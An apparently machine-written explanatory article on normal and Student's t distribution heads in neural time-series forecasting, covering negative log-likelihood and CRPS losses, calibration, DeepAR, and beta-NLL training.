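# Normal and Student's t Output Heads in Neural Time-Series Forecasting

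## From point forecasts to predicted distributions

A time series is a sequence of measurements made at successive times, such as the hourly electricity demand of a city or the daily sales of a shop. Time-series forecasting estimates future values from past ones, often using other information such as the weather or the calendar. A point forecast gives one number for each future time, while a probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution, which shows how likely each range of values is. Neural networks can produce either. Many that produce distributions end in a layer that outputs the parameters of a standard family, often the normal distribution or Student's t distribution. For each future value, the network then predicts the distribution's centre and width and, with Student's t, the heaviness of its tails.

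### Why a best guess is not enough

A greengrocer orders strawberries each evening for the next day. A kilogram costs 2 euros and sells for 8, and unsold fruit is thrown away at closing time. The best guess for tomorrow's demand is 100 kilograms. A kilogram too many loses 2 euros, while a kilogram too few forgoes 6 euros of profit. Ordering 100 would make sense if these losses were equal. One more kilogram is worth ordering as long as 6 times the chance of selling it exceeds 2 times the chance of throwing it away. The two values are equal at the amount that demand has a 75% chance of staying below.

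The right amount to order depends on the spread of demand, which the best guess does not include. If demand follows a normal distribution (a symmetric bell curve) centred on 100 kilograms, the right order is about 103 kilograms when the standard deviation is 5 and about 113 when it is 20.

Larger decisions also need more than a point forecast. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of health authorities planning hospital capacity and power-system operators balancing supply against demand. It adds that in financial risk management, the tails of the distribution matter more than its expected value.

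### The distribution head and its loss

In a neural forecaster, the backbone is everything before the last layer. It turns the recent history of a series into a vector of internal features, $h$. The distribution head is the last layer, which turns those features into the parameters of a distribution. For a normal distribution it needs two of them, so it starts with a linear layer that computes two raw numbers:

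$$z_1 = w_1 \cdot h + b_1, \qquad z_2 = w_2 \cdot h + b_2$$

The weights $w$ and offsets $b$ come from training, and the raw numbers can take any value, positive or negative. So can the location of a normal distribution, and the head can use the first number as it stands: $\mu = z_1$. The scale has to be positive. The head therefore passes the second number through a function with only positive values, for example the exponential: $\sigma = e^{z_2}$. A raw output of 3 becomes a scale of about 20, and a raw output of −1 becomes a scale of about 0.37. These two parameters fix the whole curve, whose density at a value $y$ is

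$$f(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The probability of a range of values is the area under the density curve over that range. The height of the curve is not itself a probability, and it can be well above 1 when the curve is very narrow.

Training uses stretches of the past for which the next value is already on record. The loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of the density that the model gave to the value that occurred:

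$$-\ln f(y) = \ln\sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

Reducing $\sigma$ lowers the first term of the loss but raises the second whenever the forecast misses. Over many similar situations, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the root-mean-square error of the forecasts. Training therefore needs no target value for $\sigma$, since the sizes of the errors determine it.

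The normal distribution has thin tails. Under it, an outcome more than four scales from the centre has a probability of about 1 in 16,000, but in many real series, holidays, outages or market shocks produce such outcomes far more often. Student's t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. A third parameter, the degrees of freedom, sets how heavy they are, and the head produces a third raw output for it. With three degrees of freedom, an outcome more than four scales from the centre has a probability of about 1 in 36. As the degrees of freedom increase, the distribution approaches the normal.

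These ideas predate today's forecasters. Bollerslev (1987), in *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices*, gave Student's t errors to GARCH, an econometric model that computes each period's variance from the sizes of recent errors and from recent variances. He rejected normal errors for both exchange rates and all five US stock indices he examined, and estimated about eight degrees of freedom for the pound against the dollar. Neural versions followed in the mid-1990s. Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added a second output to a network that predicted a mean, exponentiated that second output to get a variance, and trained both on the normal NLL. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, showed that training on squared error amounts to fitting a normal distribution with one constant width. He then replaced the single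 normal with a weighted sum of several, which is now called a mixture head.

Nix and Weigend also found that predicted error bars can fit the training data but be too narrow for new data, which is why such forecasts need to be checked. In one test, they predicted the intensity of a laser. If the errors were exactly normal, 95.4% of them would lie within two predicted standard deviations. The share was 94.9% on the training data but 88.0% on about 24,000 further points.

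### Quantiles, intervals and the pinball loss

The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value below which the outcome falls with probability $\tau$. The greengrocer's best order was the 0.75 quantile of demand. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. An 80% interval, for example, runs from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile. For a normal forecast with location 100 and scale 20, that is about 74 to 126 kilograms.

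A network can also output quantiles directly. A quantile head usually gives the nine deciles from 0.1 to 0.9 and assumes no particular family of distributions. Its training loss is the pinball loss, which for a predicted quantile $q$ and an outcome $y$ is

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

At level 0.75, the pinball loss is 0.75 for each kilogram of shortage and 0.25 for each kilogram of surplus. These are the greengrocer's costs of 6 and 2 euros divided by eight, so the same reasoning that determined the order shows that the average loss is lowest at the true 0.75 quantile. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove this for a family of quantile losses that includes the pinball loss.

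A Student's t head predicts location, scale and degrees of freedom, which together determine every quantile, including the 0.999 quantile that a risk manager may need. However, these quantiles depend on an assumed distribution shape that may be wrong. A quantile head that predicts the nine deciles assumes no shape, but it doesn't describe the distribution below the 0.1 quantile or above the 0.9 quantile.

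### Scoring a whole distribution

To compare forecasters that use different heads, evaluators need a score for the entire predicted distribution. The most common one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F(x)$ be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

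where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ equals 1 from the outcome upwards and 0 below it, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the predicted distribution. The first term in the right-hand form is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws. For a point forecast it vanishes and the CRPS becomes the absolute error, so the score has the same unit as the data. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1, and an average over the nine deciles can therefore stand in for it when a model outputs only quantiles.

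Gneiting and Raftery give the CRPS of a normal forecast in closed form. The table uses it to compare three forecasts of strawberry demand, all with location 100, on a day when demand is 110 kilograms and a day when it is 130.

| Scale | NLL at 110 | NLL at 130 | CRPS at 110 | CRPS at 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 20.5 | 7.3 | 27.2 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 24.4 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 19.9 |

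At 110 kilograms, the forecast with a scale of 10, which matches the size of the miss, does best on both scores. At 130 the miss is 20 kilograms larger, and the CRPS of the narrowest forecast rises by about the same amount. But its NLL rises from 4.5 to 20.5, because the normal NLL grows with the square of the miss. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the logarithmic score, its name for the NLL, as lacking robustness and the CRPS as a more robust alternative. In training, a few extreme values can dominate the loss of a normal head. The same values add much less to the loss under a heavy-tailed distribution, which is one of the main arguments for Student's t.

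For all their differences, the NLL and the CRPS are both proper scoring rules. A score $S$ is proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution $G$ cannot expect a better result by stating some other distribution $F$. With lower scores being better, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\,S(G,y) \le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\,S(F,y) \quad \text{for every } F$$

The score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F = G$. For the NLL, the right side exceeds the left by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\int g \ln(g/f)\,dx$, where $f$ and $g$ are the densities of $F$ and $G$. This quantity is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. For the CRPS the excess is $\int (F(x)-G(x))^2\,dx$, which is plainly positive unless the two curves coincide. (The CRPS needs distributions with a finite mean, a condition that Student's t meets only with more than one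 degree of freedom.)

A plausible score can still reward a forecaster for misstating uncertainty. One criterion used in statistics adds the squared error of the predicted mean to the predicted variance, which seems to penalize both inaccuracy and vagueness. Gneiting and Raftery note that a forecaster does best under it by reporting zero variance, whatever the real uncertainty. A network trained on that score would learn to output zero-width intervals.

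Gneiting and Raftery also compared scores on 16,015 real 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Five runs of a weather model supplied a mean and a spread for each case, and the errors of the mean were about 1.55 times as large as the spread. Each forecast was a normal distribution around the mean, with the spread multiplied by a factor $r$. The best $r$ was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the NLL. Under an improper score, the density at the outcome without the logarithm, the best $r$ was 0.05, which would have made forecasts that were already too narrow twenty times narrower.

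The gap between 1.62 and 2.41 matters for distribution heads because a normal head trained by NLL on heavy-tailed data can end up too wide for ordinary days. Both proper scores are lowest at the true distribution, but when no value of $r$ makes the normal curve match it, each score has its own best value. The normal NLL penalizes large misses so heavily that its best value tends to give a wider curve.

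### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is the agreement between a forecast's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It concerns whether the probabilities can be trusted, which is a separate question from how well the forecast scores. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval. For example, 80% intervals should contain the outcome on about 80 of 100 days. The forecaster is overconfident if they contain it on only 60 days and underconfident if they contain it on 95.

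Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of foundation models, measure calibration at all nine deciles with the probabilistic calibration error (PCE):

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{\tau\in\{0.1,\dots,0.9\}}\left|\,\tau - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{y_t \le \hat q_{\tau,t}\}\right|$$

Here $\hat q_{\tau,t}$ is the predicted quantile for time $t$, and the inner average is the share of the $N$ outcomes that fell at or below their predicted quantiles. A value of zero means perfect calibration, and the maximum of 0.5 occurs when every outcome lies above all its predicted quantiles or every outcome lies below all of them. Adler and colleagues loosely treat forecasts with values under 0.05 as much better calibrated than those with values above 0.15.

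Suppose outcomes are normal and a forecaster predicts the right location but half the right scale. Its 80% intervals then cover only 48% of outcomes, and the PCE is about 0.10. With twice the right scale, the intervals cover 99% of outcomes, and the PCE is about 0.11. Because the PCE is nearly the same in both cases, a reader also needs the coverage to tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery showed this with a simulation of 10,000 steps. At each step they drew a current state $\mu_t$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees the state and predicts the second distribution exactly. A climatological forecaster ignores the state and always predicts the long-run distribution of outcomes,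 which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, like a greengrocer who expects the same range of sales in a heatwave and in a storm. The first two rows of the table give the published results for these forecasters. The last row adds a calculated result for a forecaster who sees the state but halves the scale.

| Forecast | Coverage of 90% interval | Interval width | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
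| Current state, true scale | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Current state, half the true scale | 59% | 1.64 | 0.61 | 2.23 |

The ideal and climatological forecasters have practically the same coverage, and over a long enough run both would have a PCE of zero. They differ in sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. The climatological intervals are 41% wider and identical every day, so they don't help in deciding what to do tomorrow. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues therefore set the goal of making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

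The last row of the table shows why the CRPS alone cannot measure calibration. The forecaster with half the true scale is badly overconfident, yet its CRPS of 0.61 is better than the calibrated long-run forecast's 0.78, because its more accurate centre more than makes up for the wrong width. A low CRPS can thus come from accurate locations, accurate widths or a mixture of the two. Adler and colleagues raise the same objection to the weighted quantile loss, a rescaled pinball loss common in benchmarks, which can closely follow the accuracy of the point forecast. The NLL reverses the ranking here, with 2.23 for the overconfident forecast and 1.75 for the calibrated one, because it penalises misses far outside a narrow curve more heavily, but it also blends calibration with sharpness.

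Coverage and width can mislead even when reported together, if both are averaged over time. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose next value is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared three methods for constructing 95% intervals. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The average width was 4.00 for intervals from the true quantiles at each step and 5.45 for intervals from the long-run distribution. The third method, designed to minimise average width, reached 3.79 by shrinking the interval to a single point when the next value was most uncertain. Under a proper interval score, which adds to the width a penalty proportional to the distance of any miss, the true quantiles had the best (lowest) score at 9.55, followed by the minimum-width method at 10.64 and the long-run intervals at 16.09.

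### Forecasting series absent from training

Neural forecasters were traditionally trained on the series they were to forecast, or on closely related ones. A time-series foundation model is instead pretrained once on a large and varied collection of series, with the aim of forecasting new ones. In zero-shot use, the model forecasts a new series from its observed history without re-estimating its parameters (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*).

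Sources disagree on how well zero-shot time-series foundation models perform relative to models built for one task. *$t_0$* (2026), the technical report on one such foundation model, reports that the best of them outperform tuned, task-specific baselines on public benchmarks. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites benchmarks on which they are competitive with finely tuned baselines but do not surpass them, and on which they trail statistical methods for irregular series.

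The output head matters more in zero-shot use. Pretraining fixes the mapping from features to scale, and a shop's sales history is used only as input, so no training step on that shop's data can correct intervals that are too narrow. The same head must also serve counts, prices and temperatures. Adler and colleagues note that a negative binomial distribution suits counts while a Student's t suits continuous values in general. A developer who builds a single parametric family into a foundation model has to choose it before knowing which series users will bring.

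## DeepAR and the training of a normal head

DeepAR was the first widely used neural forecaster with a distribution head. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) designed it at Amazon, which needs forecasts for hundreds of thousands of products at once. Earlier methods usually fitted a separate model to each series, which works badly for a product that went on sale only a few weeks ago. DeepAR trains a single network on all the series, so it applies patterns learned from older products, such as a rise in sales before Christmas, to products with almost no history. Unlike a foundation model, it needs training on the user's own collection of series.

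### From network features to a scaled normal distribution

The backbone is a recurrent network, which processes a series one step at a time and carries a vector of features forward. For series $i$ at time $t$, the features are

$$h_{i,t} = h(h_{i,t-1},\; z_{i,t-1},\; x_{i,t})$$

where $z_{i,t-1}$ is the previous value of the series and $x_{i,t}$ holds other known information, such as the week of the year, the product's age and its category. The function $h$ has the same weights for every series. The location and the raw value for the scale are both affine functions of these features (a weighted sum plus an offset). To make the scale positive, DeepAR uses softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, instead of the exponential:

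$$\sigma = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,w_\sigma \cdot h_{i,t} + b_\sigma}\big)$$

Softplus is close to the exponential for very negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. When the raw output rises from 3 to 6, softplus raises the scale from about 3 to about 6, while the exponential would raise it from about 20 to 403. With softplus, a moderate change in the features therefore can't make the scale grow suddenly by a huge factor.

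Sales volumes at Amazon differ by orders of magnitude, with a few products selling fast and many selling slowly. A network's internal functions work well only on inputs within a limited range, so DeepAR divides every input value of a series by a factor $\nu_i$, which is one plus the average of the past values that the network receives. It then multiplies the head's location and scale by the same factor. Suppose a shop has sold 99 kilograms of strawberries a day on average, so $\nu = 100$. Yesterday's sales of 120 kilograms enter the network as 1.2. If the head then outputs a location of 1.05 and a scale of 0.2, the forecast is a normal distribution with location 105 and scale 20.

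The scaling also evens out the influence of different series on training. With $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ for the head's outputs before rescaling, the negative log-likelihood becomes

$$-\ln f(z) = \ln \nu + \ln \sigma' + \frac{(z/\nu - \mu')^2}{2\sigma'^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The term $\ln\nu$ does not depend on the network's weights, and the rest depends only on relative errors. A 10% error on a product that sells 10,000 units a week therefore counts as much as a 10% error on one that sells ten. But fast sellers are rare and uniform sampling would seldom pick them, so Salinas and colleagues sampled each series with probability proportional to $\nu_i$.

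Many retail series are counts, often zeros and ones, which a continuous normal distribution describes poorly. For these series, DeepAR can use a negative binomial head. The negative binomial distribution covers the whole numbers from zero up. It has a mean $\mu$ and a shape parameter $\alpha$, and its variance is $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$. Both parameters must be positive, so DeepAR applies softplus to the network outputs that produce them.

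### Training on true values and forecasting on sampled ones

Salinas and colleagues cut the past values of each series into many overlapping windows. For weekly sales, each window had 52 weeks of history followed by 52 weeks to predict. At every step, the network receives the true previous value and outputs a distribution for the next one. The loss sums the negative log-likelihoods of the true values under these distributions. Because every value in the window is already known, each step is a one-step forecast and the loss needs no sampling.

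At forecast time, the true values run out after the first step. DeepAR then uses autoregressive sampling:

1. The network processes the known history and outputs a distribution for the first future value.
2. A random draw from that distribution stands in for the unknown value.
3. The draw goes back into the network as the previous value, and the network outputs a distribution for the next step.
4. The procedure repeats to the end of the horizon, which gives one possible future, or sample path.

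Salinas and colleagues drew 200 such paths for each forecast. To estimate the 0.9 quantile of sales in week 20, one takes roughly the 180th smallest of the 200 values for that week.

One step ahead, no sampling is necessary, since the head's parameters give every quantile exactly. Two steps ahead, the distribution depends on a first value that is still unknown:

$$p(z_2 \mid \text{history}) = \int p(z_2 \mid z_1, \text{history})\; p(z_1 \mid \text{history})\; dz_1$$

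Each possible $z_1$ produces a normal distribution for $z_2$, with a location and scale that depend on $z_1$ through the whole network. The marginal distribution of $z_2$ is therefore a mixture of infinitely many normals, which is generally not normal and has no closed form. Each further step adds another integral. Sampling replaces the integrals with an average over paths, but it loses some of the advantage of a parametric head in the tails, because only about two of 200 paths lie above the 0.99 quantile.

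Sample paths also preserve the dependence between steps, which affects the spread of totals. If a shop orders for nine weeks at once and each week's demand has a standard deviation of 20, the standard deviation of the total is 60 if the weeks are independent and 180 if they are perfectly correlated. The nine weekly distributions are the same in both cases, so they can't be used alone to find the spread of the total. With sample paths, the shop can sum each path and take quantiles of the 200 totals.

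A known weakness of this procedure is that errors can build up in forecasting, because the network receives its own draws instead of the true values it received in training. Salinas and colleagues tried variants of scheduled sampling, which feeds some of the network's own draws back to it during training. Accuracy did not improve significantly and training slowed, so they kept to true values. Later experiments with other forecasting models showed overconfidence in long autoregressive forecasts.

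### Accuracy and coverage in the original tests

Salinas and colleagues compared DeepAR with earlier methods on three collections of sales counts: monthly sales of 1,046 car parts, and weekly sales of 39,700 and about 535,000 Amazon products. They measured the pinball loss at the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles for various lead times and periods. The table gives average losses relative to the strongest earlier method, and lower is better.

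| Model | Car parts | Amazon, smaller set | Amazon, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, normal head | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Recurrent network, negative binomial head, no scaling | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| DeepAR, negative binomial head | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

DeepAR reduces loss by about 15% on average, as the paper's summary states. The version with a normal head did no better than older methods on any of the three datasets. It also lacked weighted sampling, so the last row does not isolate the effect of the distribution. The car parts data allow a fairer comparison because their sales volumes are less uneven, which makes sampling matter less. On those data, the simpler network had a loss of 1.19 with a normal head and 0.99 with a negative binomial head.

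For continuous data, the paper reports only point forecasts. On the hourly electricity use of 370 customers, DeepAR's total absolute error was 7% of total consumption, compared with 16% for a matrix factorization method. On the occupancy of 963 freeway lanes near San Francisco, the figures were 17% and 20%.

The coverage test used the smaller Amazon dataset. For each percentile of the predicted distribution, Salinas and colleagues counted the share of products whose actual sales fell below it, first for a single week and then for a nine-week total. They published the results only as curves, and judged DeepAR better calibrated overall than an earlier state-space model. They also shuffled the 200 draws within each week, which keeps every weekly distribution the same but breaks the link between weeks in each sample path. The shuffling had no effect on the single-week results, but for the nine-week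 total it made calibration worse and raised the loss at the 0.9 quantile by 10%, so the paths carried useful information about how weeks move together. Because this dataset consists of counts, the test is evidence for the negative binomial head and does not show whether the normal head is well calibrated.

A later test, in *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting* (Jung, Kwak and colleagues, 2020), was less favourable to DeepAR. It used the daily sales of 6,032 online shops over 1,725 days, with seven-day forecasts on ten separate test weeks, and tried 72 configurations of DeepAR. DeepAR had the best pinball loss of the four models that produced distributions, at 0.132 against 0.152 for the runner-up. Its point forecasts were less accurate than those of a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without recurrence. DeepAR had a root-mean-square error of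 76.7 and a mean percentage error of 28.4%, against 72.2 and 26.7% for the perceptron. The difference in root-mean-square error is small compared with how much that error varied between test weeks, with a standard deviation of 17.9 for DeepAR and 12.6 for the perceptron.

Jung and colleagues also varied DeepAR's components. Removing per-series scaling raised the pinball loss from 0.140 to 0.162. The normal and negative binomial heads performed almost equally, with losses of 0.140 and 0.138. The contrast with the Amazon results is understandable, because Jung and colleagues kept only shops with sales every day since the start of 2019. Daily counts that never reach zero are closer to continuous data than the sales of a slow-moving product.

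One study attributed DeepAR's weaker point forecasts mainly to the recurrent network, which may not carry information from the distant past well. It also suggested that a better output distribution could improve point accuracy, but did not examine the training loss. Other researchers have found that likelihood training can make the location that a normal head predicts less accurate.

### The gradients of the normal likelihood

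Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss. The size and direction of each step come from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when an output changes. With $e = y - \mu$ for the error, the loss of a normal head is $\ln\sigma + e^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. Only the second term contains $\mu$, and differentiating both terms with respect to $\sigma$ gives $1/\sigma$ and $-e^2/\sigma^3$. The two gradients are therefore

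$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{e}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{e^2}{\sigma^3} = \frac{\sigma^2 - e^2}{\sigma^3}$$

The gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the mean is the error divided by the variance. An error of 0.5 gives a gradient of size 50 when the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.1, and of size 0.5 when it is 1. Training on half the squared error would give 0.5 in both cases. The gradient with respect to $\sigma$ is zero when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error. For the same error of 0.5, it is −240 when $\sigma$ is 0.1, which pushes strongly towards a wider distribution, and 0.75 when $\sigma$ is 1, which pushes mildly towards a narrower one.

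The scale can usually adapt faster than the location, because widening the distribution in some region takes a change in one number, while fitting the location there may take features the backbone hasn't learned yet. Once the scale has grown to match the error, the location's gradient has size $|e|/e^2 = 1/|e|$. A point with an error of 0.01 then has a gradient of 100, and a point with an error of 0.5 has a gradient of 2. Squared error would instead give more weight to the larger error, with gradients of 0.01 and 0.5 respectively.

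Points that the network fits poorly early in training get a large variance, which reduces their influence on the shared weights, while well-fitted points get an ever smaller variance and an ever larger influence. The network can then almost stop improving on the poorly fitted points, and their wide distributions make the failure look like noise in the data.

### The sine curve and beta-NLL

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that a network with a normal head trained on the NLL can fit poorly even on a simple problem. The data followed a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit after about 100,000 updates. The same kind of network with a normal head, trained on the NLL,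 still fit poorly after 10 million updates. The result held across ten random seeds and different optimizers and architectures, although larger networks tended to do better.

The network first found roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the distance of the curve from the line. Errors above and below the line balanced, so little pushed the fit away from it. The network then began to fit the curve at one end, where the variance shrank towards the true noise. If the fit is still a flat line through the rest of the sine wave, with a typical error of about 0.28, the variance there is 800 times as large as in the fitted region, and each error gets 1/800 of the weight. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as equivalent to training on squared error with fewer samples from the difficult region. In their run, the effective probability of picking a point there fell from 1 in 1,000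 to about 1 in 100,000.

The true curve still minimizes the NLL, because the NLL is a proper scoring rule, but gradient descent may take impractically long to reach it.

Their remedy, beta-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

$$L_\beta = \big\lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \big\rfloor \left( \ln\sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} \right)$$

The brackets mark a stop-gradient, which means training treats the factor inside as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking it. The location's gradient becomes $-e/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ this is the gradient of the ordinary NLL, and with $\beta = 1$ it is the gradient of squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point, which divides the error by the standard deviation instead of the variance. When the standard deviation equals the size of the error at every point,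 each point's gradient has size 1, however large its error. The gradient for the variance changes only by a positive factor, so it is still zero where the variance equals the squared error.

On the sine curve, beta-NLL with $\beta=0.5$ fitted well across the architectures and learning rates that Seitzer and colleagues tried, while the NLL failed for most of them. They then tested the losses on 12 standard regression datasets and a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. The table gives the number of datasets on which each loss was not significantly different from the best method, and the results for the robot arm.

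| Loss | Level with best, point error | Level with best, likelihood | Robot arm, point error | Robot arm, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.00163 | 18.7 |
| Beta-NLL, 0.5 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.00096 | 24.7 |
| Beta-NLL, 1 | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0.00102 | 21.3 |
| Squared error | 12 of 12 | – | 0.00103 | – |
| Student's t | 5 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0.00117 | 30.4 |

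Beta-NLL recovered much of the point accuracy that the NLL had lost. On the regression datasets it remained behind squared error, which was level with the best on all twelve. A loss based on Student's t gave much better likelihoods but less accurate locations on the robot arm. (Its gradient differs from the normal one in that it shrinks again for very large errors.)

In another simulation, in which an object slides along a line, Seitzer and colleagues found that the points NLL training had neglected were the moments when something acted on the object, which were the part of the data most worth predicting.

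However, beta-NLL gives up some of the protection that dividing by the variance provides against points that really are noisy. In a test on estimating depth from photographs, a $\beta$ of 0.5 reduced the point error from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.5 to −7.5. On images of clothing, the point error fell by a quarter and the likelihood again got worse. The user also has to choose $\beta$ and monitor training with the ordinary NLL, because the weighted loss no longer measures the quality of the forecast.

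### Later evidence on the trap and the remedy

The remedy has since been used in time-series forecasting. *Halo* (Cataldo, 2026) added a scale output to three recent point forecasters. It used beta-NLL for the two originally trained on squared error and a Laplace likelihood for the third, which had been trained on absolute error. On electricity prices from five markets, the point forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons. Average squared error fell by 2.6% and 3.7% for the beta-NLL models and by 16.5% for the Laplace model. Learning a scale therefore does not have to make the location estimate worse. But the Laplace model needs no $\beta$, and Cataldo did not test the plain normal NLL, so the experiment cannot show that beta-NLL was responsible for the improvement. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the calibration of the new distributions was not tested.

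*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same $1/|e|$ gradient and goes further than Seitzer and colleagues. Its method trains the location on a squared error, weighted more heavily where the predicted scale is large and the target value is rare, and trains the scale on a separate NLL with a stop-gradient on the location. The method did well on rare cases in estimating the activity of mutated proteins and ages from photographs. In those tasks, a wide distribution often indicates that similar examples are scarce. In a time series, it may equally indicate a volatile period that nobody could have predicted, and the extra weight would then go to noise.

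Other results suggest that the trap is less common than the sine curve implies. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained large networks on molecules, face images and tabular data, and stopped only when the location error no longer improved on held-out data. Plain NLL and beta-NLL then gave similar point errors. In estimating ages, for example, the error was 4.86 years with plain NLL, 4.87 with beta-NLL and 4.88 with constant variance. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies often stopped training when the validation NLL was best, before the location had converged. Early stopping cannot explain the sine curve, which was still badly fitted after 100 times as many updates as squared error needed. Network size is a more likely reason for the difference, since larger networks also did better in the sine experiment.

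Jordahn and colleagues saw the opposite failure. A large network can memorize its training data, noise included, so its errors on those data approach zero. The only remaining term of the loss is then $\ln\sigma$, which falls without limit as the scale shrinks. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) likewise describes maximum likelihood as ill-posed for such networks, and studies regularization, a penalty on complex solutions, as the remedy. Nix and Weigend's laser forecasts, whose error bars were too narrow on new data, were an early and mild case.

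Both failures occur because the scale follows the errors on the training data. These errors are larger than the real noise where the network underfits and smaller where it memorizes. Beta-NLL addresses only underfitting. To correct the collapsed scales, Jordahn and colleagues multiplied all predicted variances by a constant fitted on held-out data. Without this step, the likelihoods of every jointly trained method were extremely poor. They then trained a network for the location only, froze it, and fitted small variance heads to its intermediate layers on held-out data. This matched or beat joint training in likelihood on most tasks, and in one test 200 held-out examples were enough. Beta-NLL remained better on a dataset of Californian house prices.

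### Training a normal head on the CRPS

A more direct alternative is to keep the normal head and replace its loss. For a normal distribution, the CRPS has a closed form that is easy to differentiate:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right], \qquad z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Weather forecasters also train networks this way. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) traces the practice to a 2018 study by Rasp and Lerch, whose network turned a weather model's output into a distribution for local temperature. In time-series research, *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) attributes the growing popularity of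 the CRPS partly to the known pitfalls of the NLL.

Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, give the gradients:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\mu} = 1 - 2\Phi(z), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma} = 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

The first always lies between −1 and 1, and the second between about −0.56 and 0.23, so no single outlier can dominate a training step at the head, however narrow the forecast was. The next table compares the size of the location's gradient under four losses. The first two columns use the earlier error of 0.5, and the last gives the size once the scale has adapted to an error of any size.

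| Loss | Error 0.5, σ = 0.1 | Error 0.5, σ = 1 | σ equal to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 | size of the error |
| NLL | 50 | 0.5 | 1 / size of the error |
| Beta-NLL, 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| CRPS | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

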